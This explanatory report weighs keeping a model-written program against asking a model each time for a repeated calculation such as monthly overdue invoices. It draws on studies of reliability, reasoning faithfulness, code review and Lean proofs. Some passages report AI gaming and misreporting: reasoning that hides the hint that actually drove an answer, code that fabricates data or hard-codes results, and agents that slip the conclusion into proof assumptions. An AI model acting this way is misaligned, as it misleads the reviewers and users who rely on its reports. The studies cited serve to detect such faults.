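In one question, Qwen3-8B had to give the number of heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) in a molecule, and it had access to a program that counts them. It called the program under four of the question's five wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms in prose and got the number wrong. With the program's result in the prompt, it answered correctly under all five wordings.

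The program would have given the same count every time, but the model didn't always use it. The firm could have the same problem with a chat product that decides when to run code, because one phrasing of the question might lead to a program and another to arithmetic in prose. It is less clear how often this happens with the best current models, since the ones in this study had at most 72 billion parameters. Batching requests also affected the study's results, though repeated runs with one request at a time gave identical answers.

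### Changes behind the same model name

A provider can also change the model, or the system that runs it, without changing the name. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) list possible causes of changes in behaviour, including new weights, different hardware, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save money. They point out that a service's behaviour can change while the usual measures, such as uptime and speed, still look healthy. They also found that stability differed substantially between companies hosting the same model.

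Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, estimated how often such changes occur. Every hour for more than four months, they checked 189 endpoints, the addresses to which developers' software sends requests for particular models. Each check sent the letter "x" and requested one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely candidates for that token. Those probabilities vary from request to request, so the researchers looked for shifts in their averages.

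The researchers found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints. Six of the ten providers accounted for 36 of these, with rates between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. If changes happen at random times, a firm that uses one endpoint from one of those six providers for a year has a 55% to 89% chance of at least one change. The test can't distinguish a new model from a new chip, and a detectable change needn't make the answers worse. The test also works only where a provider reveals token probabilities, as providers did for 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers.

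Some changes make answers worse. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason for outsiders to monitor models.

Their own method uses near-ties between tokens to detect changes to a model. They send a service random prompts at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one first token. They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, a prompt with tied leading tokens becomes extremely sensitive to small changes in the model, while a prompt with one clear leader becomes almost useless for detecting them. A user's question can be of either kind, so its answer may stay the same through several small changes to the model or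 flip after the first.

### Right once and right every time

Benchmarks usually report pass@1, the share of questions a model answers correctly in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it answers correctly in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share it answers correctly in all k. If every attempt at a question has the same chance p of being right, and the attempts are independent, then

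pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The two can differ a lot for models with the same pass@1. For example, one model might have a 90% chance of being right on every question, while another is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every question | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| Always right on 90% of questions | 90% | 90% | 90% |

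Asking the first model again will usually correct a mistake, but the model could get any question wrong. The second model repeats its mistakes when asked again, but a user who knows which questions it gets right can rely on it for those.

Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this difference and released it on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 easy prompts in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. Of the 544 prompts, 316 include an image and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

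The researchers started from failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if it was simple to explain, easy for people without special knowledge, and embarrassing for a model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts. Because this last rule excluded questions that all five models answered correctly every time, the exam's scores don't estimate accuracy on everyday questions in general.

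*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that under the strictest score, family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers every prompt correctly in all four attempts, for 16 correct answers. Of the 18 models tested, the top five had a pass@1 of 96% to 98% and scored 100% on family pass@4, which gives credit for succeeding at least once. Their family pass^4 scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

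The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts and got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed only 70% of families (0.978 to the power 16), so its errors must have clustered in a few families. The same is true of the top five as a group. A model that is right 97% of the time would pass 61% of families if its errors were independent, but the group passed 85.8%. But the perfect scores on family pass@4 suggest that the leading models can answer these questions and sometimes don't, which puts them between the two models in the table.

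About 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Mistakes about position, direction or a path through an image made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects made up another 23%. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the leading models' scores. The exam shows that models sometimes miss questions they can answer, but not that a person answering 16 times in a row would do better.

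Kelly and colleagues excluded tools and limited each test to a single exchange so that the results would reflect the model rather than its tools or the software around it. With Python, a model could avoid some of the mistakes. But the two most obviously programmable categories, following symbolic rules and basic arithmetic, make up only 11 of the exam's 136 families, and most of the errors involved images, so an interpreter might raise the scores less than its value for arithmetic would suggest.

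### Twelve monthly totals

Suppose the firm asks a model for its overdue total every month, and each answer has a 97% chance of being right. This is within the range of the top models' single-attempt scores on Humanity's First Exam, though the real figure would depend on the number of invoices and the model. If errors are independent, the chance that all twelve answers are right is

0.97¹² ≈ 0.69

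So even if the model is right 97% of the time, the firm has almost a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong total during the year.

Suppose the firm instead asks for a program and uses it all year. The program has a 95% chance of being right. In the simplest case, the twelve totals are either all right or all wrong, depending on whether the program is right.

| Outcome over a year | New answer each month | One kept program |
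|---|---|---|
| All twelve right | 69% | 95% |
| Exactly one wrong | 26% | 0% |
| Two to eleven wrong | 5% | 0% |
| All twelve wrong | almost 0% | 5% |
| Average number wrong | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The program gives the firm a much better chance of a year without errors, even though it produces more wrong totals on average. The program is safer if even one wrong total means restating the year's accounts, but the monthly answers do less damage if each wrong total only leads to an unnecessary phone call to a customer.

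Review changes the comparison. Suppose a careful check catches an existing mistake 80% of the time. Checking the program once cuts the chance of a wrong year from 5% to 1%, and the average number of wrong totals from 0.60 to 0.12. Checking a single month's answer lowers the average only from 0.36 to about 0.34, because the other eleven remain unchecked. Checking all twelve would lower it to 0.07, which is better than the program's 0.12 but takes twelve reviews instead of one.

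Reusing a program turns scattered errors into one repeated error, which a single review can find or miss. If the reviewer misses it, the firm may have no further warning, because totals that are all wrong in the same way can look consistent, while one wrong total may look odd next to eleven right ones.

Scattered errors are also easier to catch by asking again. If the firm asks three times each month and errors are independent, the chance that two or more answers are wrong is about 0.3%. The majority answer would then be right in all twelve months about 97% of the time, slightly more often than with the unreviewed program. Khatchadourian and Franco recommend comparing several runs for important decisions.

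However, the results of Humanity's First Exam suggest that the firm shouldn't count on errors being independent. If the model tends to make mistakes on the same feature of the invoice list every time, the three answers may agree and all be wrong. If the firm asks only once a month, such clustering raises the chance of a perfect year above 69%, to as much as 97% if the model is either right in every month or wrong in every month.

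A program with a mistake in it can still give the right answer on some inputs. Suppose the firm wants to include invoices that are exactly 30 days overdue, but its program includes only those more than 30 days overdue. The total will be right in every month when no invoice is exactly 30 days overdue. It could be right from January to August and wrong in September, and a reviewer who checked January's total by hand would have found no error.

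### What can still change when the firm reruns a program

Once the firm has saved the program, running it doesn't involve a request to a model. The total therefore no longer depends on sampling, on which other users' requests are in the same batch, on how the question is worded, or on whether the provider has replaced the model.

This protection lasts only as long as the firm keeps the same program. If it asks for a new one each month, the model may count from the due date in one version and the issue date in another. The risk varies by model. In Khatchadourian and Franco's SQL task, only GPT-OSS-120B wrote different queries for the same request. Those were short queries against a small, invented database, and longer programs can vary in more ways. Two different queries can still give the same total, so the percentages don't show how often a new query would have changed the result.

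A saved program can also give a different result when its data change. If it reads the firm's live records, a rerun of March's report in June will leave out invoices that customers have paid since. The program in the invoice example takes the date as an input, so anyone can repeat the calculation for 31 March. If it used today's date instead, its total would change as more invoices became overdue. To reproduce an old total, the firm has to save the data and the date along with the code.

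A program that uses random numbers needs a saved seed, the starting value for its random sequence, to give the same result again. If the firm picks 20 invoices at random for an audit, a colleague will need the same seed and the same list in the same order to pick the same 20.

Results can also depend on the hardware and the software library. Thinking Machines notes that its matrix multiplication gives the same result every time on one system, but may give a different result on another chip or with another version of PyTorch, the library that carries it out. Rounding can also affect ordinary sums. In another Thinking Machines example, a Python program adds the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in a shuffled order 10,000 times and gets 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero. The differences are far too small to affect an invoice total, but they could make a program report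 that two equal amounts don't match. Storing money as a whole number of cents avoids the problem.

To make a result repeatable, a firm might save what Khatchadourian and Franco stored for each run: the versions of Python, the operating system and the libraries, the model and its settings, and the version of the source documents. Rerunning a saved program requires most of the same records, but not the model's settings.

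The program may also fail to run on a colleague's computer. There is little evidence on how often this happens with model-written code. Khatchadourian and Franco's models wrote queries for a single database, and Tong and colleagues ran programs in an interpreter that already had libraries such as PuLP installed. Neither result shows how often the same code would work on another machine. A program that uses PuLP will stop with an error on a computer without it, even if it worked in the provider's container. The invoice program needs only Python's built-in date module, so it should run almost anywhere that has Python. For anything more complicated, the firm can check by running the program once on a clean machine before relying on it.

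## What can a reviewer check in a program that cannot be checked in an answer?

A saved program gives the firm the same total whenever it runs on the same data, but that total can be wrong. Suppose the firm asked for invoices more than 30 days overdue, and the model wrote a program that counts the days from the issue date instead of the due date. On 31 March, invoice A is 80 days past its issue date, B is 39 and C is 16, so the program adds A and B and prints $2,000 instead of $1,200.

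The figure itself gives no sign of this. $2,000 is a plausible amount for a firm with $2,500 in unpaid invoices, and someone who sees only the total would have to redo the calculation to find the mistake. Someone who has the program can find it in the condition that selects the invoices:

```python
if (today - issued).days > days
```

The correct program has `due` instead of `issued`. A reviewer who knows what the firm means by "overdue" hardly needs to know Python to notice the error.

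A model's written reasoning can expose the same mistake. If the model wrote that invoice B counts because it dates from 39 days ago, the reader could object. But a model could also write a correct explanation based on due dates and still give a total of $2,000, because its written reasoning may have had little to do with its answer. That can't happen with a program, because Python computes the total from the condition the reviewer reads.

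### Reasoning that leaves out what decided the answer

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. They can't observe this directly, so they add an influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. If its reasoning then derives C from the facts of the question without mentioning the expert, the reasoning is unfaithful.

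Yanda Chen and others ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hints. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six kinds, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

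A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final replies. A user who reads only the reply would therefore usually miss the hint's influence, even when it is acknowledged in the reasoning.

Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement takes judgment. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. This variation makes small differences between models unreliable, but it is too small to explain a range from 40% to 90%.

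A planted hint is unusual, and an explanation that omits one influence may still describe others correctly. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a problem closer to the invoice example. In what it calls "silent error corrections", a model makes a mistake in its written steps and then corrects it internally without changing the text. A reviewer who finds a wrong step in such an explanation can't conclude that the answer is wrong. Even if every step is correct, the model may have reached the answer another way.

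There is also evidence in favour of written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether they carry through to what follows, and finds that the influence of the written steps depends on the task's difficulty. This makes sense for calculations, since a model might add up three invoices without using its written steps but probably relies on its written running totals when there are 40. The answer to a long calculation is therefore more likely to depend on the written reasoning, though a reader can't tell from the text whether it does.

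One way to avoid the problem is to run a program that the model writes, as in PAL. Young describes Faithful CoT, a method of this kind that Lyu and others proposed, as faithful by construction, but adds that it doesn't extend to open-ended questions that can't be translated into symbols. This faithfulness also covers only the steps from the program to the output. The firm's mistake arose earlier, when the model turned "overdue" into a condition about issue dates.

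### Checking the invoice program

The most direct check is to read the program, which can show that people did something different from what they said they did. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a scientific paper that claimed 1,000 random iterations of a procedure for testing its predictions. An AI reviewer read the accompanying Python code and found that it ran only 68 fixed splits of the data, one for each brain region in the study. Nobody could have discovered this from the paper's description of its methods.

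A reviewer can also write a test case, which is an input with a known correct output:

```python
test = [("T", 100, date(2026, 2, 20), date(2026, 3, 22))]
assert overdue_total(test, date(2026, 3, 31)) == 0
```

This invoice is 39 days past its issue date but only 9 days overdue, so the total should be zero. The correct program passes, but the faulty one returns 100, so Python stops with an error. An invoice like A would not reveal the fault because both programs include it in the total.

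Tests mostly find mistakes that somebody has thought of. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) used 29 known bugs from real Python projects. The projects' existing tests, which people had written for general purposes, caught five of them. Tests written by a model caught 20, but the model had seen a description of each bug and the code that fixed it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether people or models write better tests. It does show that testing for a bug is much easier after someone has found it, though the model's tests still missed nine.

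A failing test can itself be wrong. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 105 occasions on which Claude wrote code for one project. In 15 of them, it introduced an error that was found before the code was committed. Eight of these errors were in the tests and four were in the code being tested. In the other three cases, the code had changed correctly but the tests no longer matched it.

A reviewer can change an input and compare the totals without knowing how to program. Suppose the reviewer changes invoice B's issue date from 20 February to 10 March but not its due date. The total should stay the same, but the faulty program's total drops from $2,000 to $1,200, which proves that it depends on the issue date. The reviewer could run the same test on a model answering unaided, but its answer might change by chance. Young's experiment essentially applied this test to models, and it took thousands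 of runs to estimate how often they acknowledged an influence.

If the error entered the program later, the program's version history can show when. Tools such as Git keep each saved version and show which lines differ between any two. When September's total jumps, the firm can see that someone replaced `due` with `issued` on 3 September. A saved chat also keeps the requests and replies, but if the model interpreted "overdue" differently in September than in August, the chat may not contain a line that shows the change.

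A program can also write a log, a record of what it did as it ran. For the faulty program, a log of the selected invoices might look like this:

| Invoice | Days counted | Included |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | Yes |
| B | 39 | Yes |
| C | 16 | No |

An accountant who can't read Python but knows that B fell due nine days ago would see from the log that something is wrong. This works only if the log prints the same number the condition uses. If a separate line calculates the days for the log, the log can be as misleading as an unfaithful explanation.

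*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes a much larger system built on the same principle. Its models test medical hypotheses using brain and heart scans, and save the plan, the outlines of the organs or tumours, the code and the statistics as separate files. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, 86.6% of runs reported the four results that a reviewer needs for an independent check: the type of test, the sample sizes, the size of the effect and the p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. This percentage does not measure how many runs were right.

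### Mistakes that survive a successful run

The mistake in the $2,000 program is a specification error. The user can also cause such an error. In an example from *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), a student had to sort part of a list but asked the model to reverse it, and the model wrote a program that did so.

Python can't detect either mistake, and tests detect them only if the expected results come from someone who understands the task. If the firm asks the model for both the program and the tests, the model may count from the issue date in both, in which case every test will pass.

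Another kind of faulty program doesn't do the calculation at all:

```python
def overdue_total(invoices, today, days=30):
    return 1200
```

A program with a hard-coded total of $1,200 gives the right answer for March and passes any test based on March's invoices. But the model worked out that total outside the program, so a reviewer who runs the program learns no more than they would from the model's unaided answer. The hard-coded total is easy to see in a short program, but in a long one it is quicker to change an invoice and check whether the total changes.

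Stoffl and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts in the code of ten systems, including two versions of their own. Depending on the system, between 0.2% and 10.9% of the code generated artificial data where it should have used real measurements. They also report rates of 0.7% to 17.2% for hard-coded values in the significance tests, but describe these values in two ways. In their discussion, they describe them as p-values that the model typed in rather than computed, which would be a serious fault. In a table caption, they describe a typed-in significance threshold, which is ordinary practice because researchers usually set one in advance, at 0.05. The rates for hard-coded values are therefore weak evidence of cheating.

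A model also makes choices before it writes any code. In the original invoice program, it copied the firm's data into the code. If it had left out an invoice or typed $1,020 for $1,200, the calculation would have been correct for the wrong list, and a reviewer who read only the condition would have approved it. With larger tasks, the model may choose between two versions of a spreadsheet or decide whether disputed invoices count as unpaid. A reviewer can see from the program which file it opens, but not that another version existed. The model can explain why it chose that file, but the explanation is also written reasoning and may be unfaithful.

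Programs also get harder to read as they grow. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) found that most of the scientists interviewed were confident they could verify model-written code, but their usage logs showed several cases where they had failed to do so. Some relied on the model's own explanation of its code, which is circular. In *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), 19 of the 20 developers interviewed said that AI tools produce valid-looking code with subtle bugs that are hard to spot by simple inspection.

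Automatic checks help with some of this. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu (2026) used software to scan 302,600 changes made by five AI coding assistants for known kinds of code problems. Depending on the assistant, 7.5% to 14.8% of changes introduced at least one issue, ranging from poor style to security weaknesses. But a scanner has no basis for flagging `issued` without the firm's definition of "overdue".

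### How often people find the mistakes

Reviewers can miss a mistake that is in plain view. Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion, like the test above, is a line that states what must be true of a result and stops the program if it isn't. Each programmer saw ten short functions, which they were to assume were correct, and judged whether a model-written assertion described each one accurately.

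The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

In one of the paper's examples, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The model's assertion should compare numbers in different positions, but its condition is `if i != j`, where `i` and `j` are the numbers themselves, so it skips pairs of equal numbers. For the list 3, 3, 8 and a distance of 1, the function correctly reports a close pair, but the assertion skips the two 3s and fails. Like the mistake with `issued`, this one takes up a few characters of readable code.

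Most of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in ordinary language. The comments didn't improve accuracy overall. Poor comments reduced accuracy compared with good ones, and raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. The functions were short and half of the assertions were wrong by design, so the percentages don't carry over directly to everyday work. Longer programs with rarer mistakes could easily be harder to review.

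People with less experience have trouble even understanding the code. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners understood model-written code in 52 of 160 tasks (32.5%), and understood it less often when it contained bugs.

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied marketing and sales professionals who had never worked as programmers. Participants saw an explanation of a model's data analysis but not the code. In one task, the model had to find how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of ten participants noticed. When the explanation was divided into clear steps, eight of nine noticed, but when the steps also included suggestions of alternative methods, only four of nine did.

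These groups are too small to establish which format is best. But every participant missed some serious flaws, even though all had been warned that the AI often made mistakes and the top three in the first group earned a bonus. Participants were also more likely to notice a mistake in a step than a missing step. Virk and Liu had made sure that the explanations matched the code, but a user of an ordinary chat product can't assume that they match.

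Missing steps are hard to notice even in one's own code. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, gave applicants for research jobs at the World Bank a set of test scores in which 99 stood for a missing score, as documented in the notes supplied with the data. An applicant who didn't remove the 99s would find that a teaching programme had an effect when it had almost none.

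Among applicants who had shown that they could run the analysis, only 7.8% noticed the problem when the false result agreed with earlier research. The share was about 1.4 percentage points higher when the result contradicted earlier research, but that difference is only borderline significant. The applicants wrote their own code, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people review code written by a model. It suggests, though, that a reviewer may not closely check an unsurprising total like $2,000.

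A failing test makes a reviewer's job easier, because the reviewer knows there is a problem without having to suspect one first. Pădurean and colleagues gave 917 programming students model-written code that failed hidden tests. Some failures came from the student's request or the model's mistake, and others from a small bug the researchers had inserted into a correct program. The students saw the failures and could edit the code or ask the model again. They edited the code more often when the bug had been inserted, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. The study doesn't show how many of the bugs they would have noticed without the tests, so it can't be compared with the 49% in Kaufman and Murali's experiment.

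A label saying that AI wrote the code is a much vaguer warning. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed files of about 77 lines. The participants looked at complex code for up to 60% longer when it had such a label, but didn't scan it more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't record how many the participants found.

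In an experiment reported in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 125 students and professionals chose between two AI-written fixes for a security flaw. Some switched after being told, falsely, that a person had written the other fix.

These experiments give good reason to doubt that people will notice a mistake just because it is visible in the code. But none of them showed people the same mistake in both a written answer and a program, so they can't show how much better or worse people would do with an answer alone.

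### Proofs checked by a computer

Mathematicians can hand over much more of the checking to a computer. In Lean, the proof language used in *AutoformBench*, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Nobody needs to read the steps to know they are valid, however many there are. A proof also covers every case its statement describes, unlike a test, which checks only one input.

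Someone still has to read the statement. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, illustrate this with a well-known inequality. For any two numbers a and b that are zero or greater,

√(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2.

If a model writes the conditions in Lean as a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1, the kernel will accept a valid proof of this version, but the proof doesn't cover a = 0.5. As with the issue date, a small change in one condition produces a correct solution to a different problem.

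Mickus and Petkevičius found such gaps in a joint effort to prove results about fast multiplication. Five of its ten projects were marked "Proved" on the platform that hosts them, but only three proved the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed numbers.

In a larger audit, *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate 20 research papers on mathematical optimisation into Lean. All 20 translations passed Lean's checks with no gaps in the proofs. Four experts then compared the formal statements with the papers, with two experts assigned to each paper. They judged 473 statements faithful to the original. Bai and colleagues give the total as 494, but their counts for the individual papers add up to 497. So 21 or 24 statements, between 4% and 5%, had a valid proof but did not match the paper.

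Some of these differences may have arisen while the agents were looking for proofs. After repeated failures, an agent could add an assumption to a statement if it judged that one was missing. This was legitimate when the paper made the same assumption elsewhere. In one unacceptable case, the new assumptions included key facts the proof was supposed to establish, which is much like writing `return 1200` instead of computing the answer.

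Models can help compare statements, but they make mistakes too. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol never approved a weakened statement, but recognised only 52.4% of the good ones. *M2F* (2026), which describes another translation system, uses models only to sort statements for human review, because the model that checks a statement may share the blind spots of the one that wrote it.

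For high-stakes proofs, Lean's documentation recommends that a person write the statement first. A tool then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. This prevents a model from changing the statement unnoticed, but it doesn't show whether the person wrote the right one. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes the remaining human job as "checking that the formal statement is the theorem we meant".

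Comparing statements is a much smaller job than reading everything. The corrected translations of the 20 papers contain 110,910 lines of Lean, while the experts had about 500 statements to compare. Some software researchers want to reduce the work of reviewing programs similarly, by having people read short assertions about what the code should do instead of the code. When Kaufman and Murali tested assertions of this kind, programmers accepted about half of the wrong ones.

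## When is it worth keeping a program for a repeated question?

A firm that needs its overdue total once has little reason to write, review and save a program. If it needs the total every month, the program may eventually cost less. How soon that happens depends on how much the program costs to set up and how much it saves each time someone uses it.

### The break-even point

Let S be the cost of writing and reviewing the program, a the cost of asking a model and checking its answer, and r the cost of running the program. After n uses, the firm has spent S + nr with the program, or na with the model. The two are equal when

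n = S / (a − r),

which is the setup cost divided by the saving per use.

In an invented example, writing and reviewing the program costs $40, each run costs $0.01, and asking a model and checking its answer costs $4.10 each time. The break-even number of uses, n, is then 40 / (4.10 − 0.01), or about 9.8, so the program is cheaper from the tenth use. After nine uses, the firm has spent $40.09 with the program or $36.90 with the model. After ten, the totals are $40.10 and $41.00.

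Most of the $4.10 pays for somebody's time. If the model's answer costs $0.10 and nobody checks it, the program saves only $0.09 per use and doesn't save money overall until the 445th use, which would take 37 years for a monthly total.

Maintenance delays the break-even point. Suppose the firm spends $20 a year keeping the program working. With monthly use, the program pays for itself in the 17th month. With quarterly use it never does, because it saves only $16.36 a year before maintenance.

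The formula can also include mistakes that nobody notices. If each costs L, and the chance of one per use is e for the model and f for the program, then

n = S / (a − r + (e − f)L).

In the earlier example of twelve monthly totals, checks that caught 80% of mistakes left a 0.6% chance of an unnoticed error in each of the model's answers and a 1% chance of a faulty program. If an unnoticed error costs $500, the program saves $2.09 per use instead of $4.09 and pays for itself by the 20th use. If an error costs more than about $1,020, the program never pays for itself. Better review raises S but can reverse this. If review catches 90% of faulty programs, the program's risk drops to 0.5%, below the 0.6% for the model's answers, so the program saves more as errors become more expensive.

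### One program for many questions

The idea of reusing a model's program dates to at least 2023. In *Natural Language Embedded Programs for Hybrid Language Symbolic Reasoning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023) had models write complete Python programs that load the libraries they need, store relevant facts, define a function and print the answer as a sentence. In one example, GPT-4 listed American presidents with their birth dates and the dates they took office, then wrote a function to find those elected after 1950 and born on a Monday.

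MIT's *Technique improves the reasoning capabilities of large language models* (2024) points out that a user with many similar questions can generate one program and change its variables. For example, to ask about Wednesdays instead of Mondays, the user changes one word in the program and doesn't need to query the model again.

The example also contains a specification error. For Mondays, the program prints Gerald Ford, Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton, and Zhang and colleagues present this as the correct answer. But Ford was never elected president. He took office when Richard Nixon resigned, and the program includes him because it checks only when each president's term began. A user who tested it on Wednesdays would get the right answer, Jimmy Carter, and see no sign of the mistake.

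Arora, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Enable Simple Systems for Generating Structured Views*, applied the same idea to collections of documents, such as official reviews of medical devices. They had a model read a small sample and write functions to extract facts from the rest, instead of reading every document. They measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of correct values that the system finds.

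The simplest version scored 13.8 points lower than having the model read everything. A version that generated many functions and combined their results, giving more weight to those that seemed reliable, scored 10.1 points higher. With 10,000 documents in each collection, it also cut how much the model had to read by a factor of 110. Newer models would change the scores, but the cost of reading every document would still grow with the collection, unlike the cost of writing the functions.

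### Measured savings

Recent work applies this to longer tasks. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026), an agent did three everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as moving one alarm and turning off the others. An agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading the results step by step. For each task, a second agent then took three to five minutes to read records of 14 to 17 successful runs and write a program to do the task.

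The programs completed all 30 new cases, and the original agent completed 29. The median program run took 0.6 seconds, compared with 46 for the agent, and cost 1/98 as much. The last column of the table adds the invented $40 from the example above to the measured setup cost.

| Task | Setup | Agent, per run | Program, per run | Break-even | Break-even with $40 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow certain artists | $0.110 | $0.0022 | $0.00002 | 50 runs | about 18,000 |
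| Change alarms | $0.063 | $0.0016 | $0.00003 | 41 runs | about 26,000 |
| Remove old songs | $0.126 | $0.0041 | $0 | 31 runs | about 9,800 |

The measured setup costs cover only the model's work. If a person also spends an hour reviewing the program, it takes thousands of runs for the savings in model fees to cover that hour, because each agent run costs so little. If someone would otherwise check every agent run, at $4 per check, the program breaks even after about ten runs. For small tasks, the decision therefore depends much more on people's time than on the price of the model.

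García-Carrasco and colleagues also had a model read all the recorded runs and write a new program for every case. This worked in all 30 cases too, but cost about three times as much as the agent and 425 times as much as the kept program, so the saving came from keeping the program rather than from using code.

A program needs to be based on more than one example. Programs based on a single recorded run completed four of ten new alarm cases and two of ten song cases, because they included details specific to that run as part of the procedure. Programs based on three recorded runs completed all ten of each. The test was fairly easy in one respect, though, because when the second agent had all the records, they already contained every request in the test, and only the data were new.

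Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, calculated the break-even point in tokens. On 400 requests that each required choosing a function and filling in its inputs, writing a program took 9,600 tokens once, while asking the model took 552 tokens each time, so the totals were equal after about 17 uses. A check against known answers rejected 16 of the 400 programs. All 16 ran without errors but gave wrong results, so someone without known answers to compare them with might have kept them.

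Instead of saving a program, a firm could save written instructions for the model to follow next time. *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 120 data-analysis tasks, such as plotting a website's user numbers if they had fallen by more than 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did each task three times.

| | Agent | Agent with written instructions | Kept program |
|---|---|---|---|
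| Average accuracy | 89% | 97% | 100% |
| Correct in all three runs | 79% | 96% | 100% |
| Input tokens per run | 21,986 | 23,138 | 321 |
| Seconds per run | 4.3 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

The instructions made the agent more accurate but no cheaper to run, because it still had to work through every step. They could also preserve a mistake. One task required the agent to compare percentage growth, but in the run the instructions were based on, it had compared totals, which happened to give the same answer. The agent scored 67% on that kind of task with those instructions and 87% without them. The model that wrote the program identified the mistake while planning and corrected it.

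That model was Claude Opus 5.5, which is much stronger than Haiku 4.5. It also wrote the instructions, but only the program carried out the model's method exactly. A firm can benefit in the same way by paying for a strong model once. The comparison leaves out that cost, so it doesn't give a break-even point.

### Tax returns

Tax calculation suits a kept program because millions of people apply the same rules to different figures. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models translate American tax forms and their instructions into code, with one function for each line that requires calculation. They ran the code on sample returns and had the model correct any function that gave a wrong value. They tested the finished program on returns that accountants had written separately. The table shows the percentage of 2025 returns with every tested value correct.

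| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 38.0 | 40.0 |
| Asked directly, with web search | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| Program, first version | 95.0 | 52.5 |
| Program, after general debugging | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Program, after function-by-function repair | 100.0 | 85.0 |

The methods may not have been tested on exactly the same returns. Han and colleagues describe 51 test returns, but the percentages for direct answers fit a total of 50 and those for programs fit 40. This can't explain GPT-6's result, because its repaired program would have scored 78% even if it had failed all 11 missing returns. Opus 5.5's first program did worse than the same model with web search, so the program's advantage depended on testing and repair.

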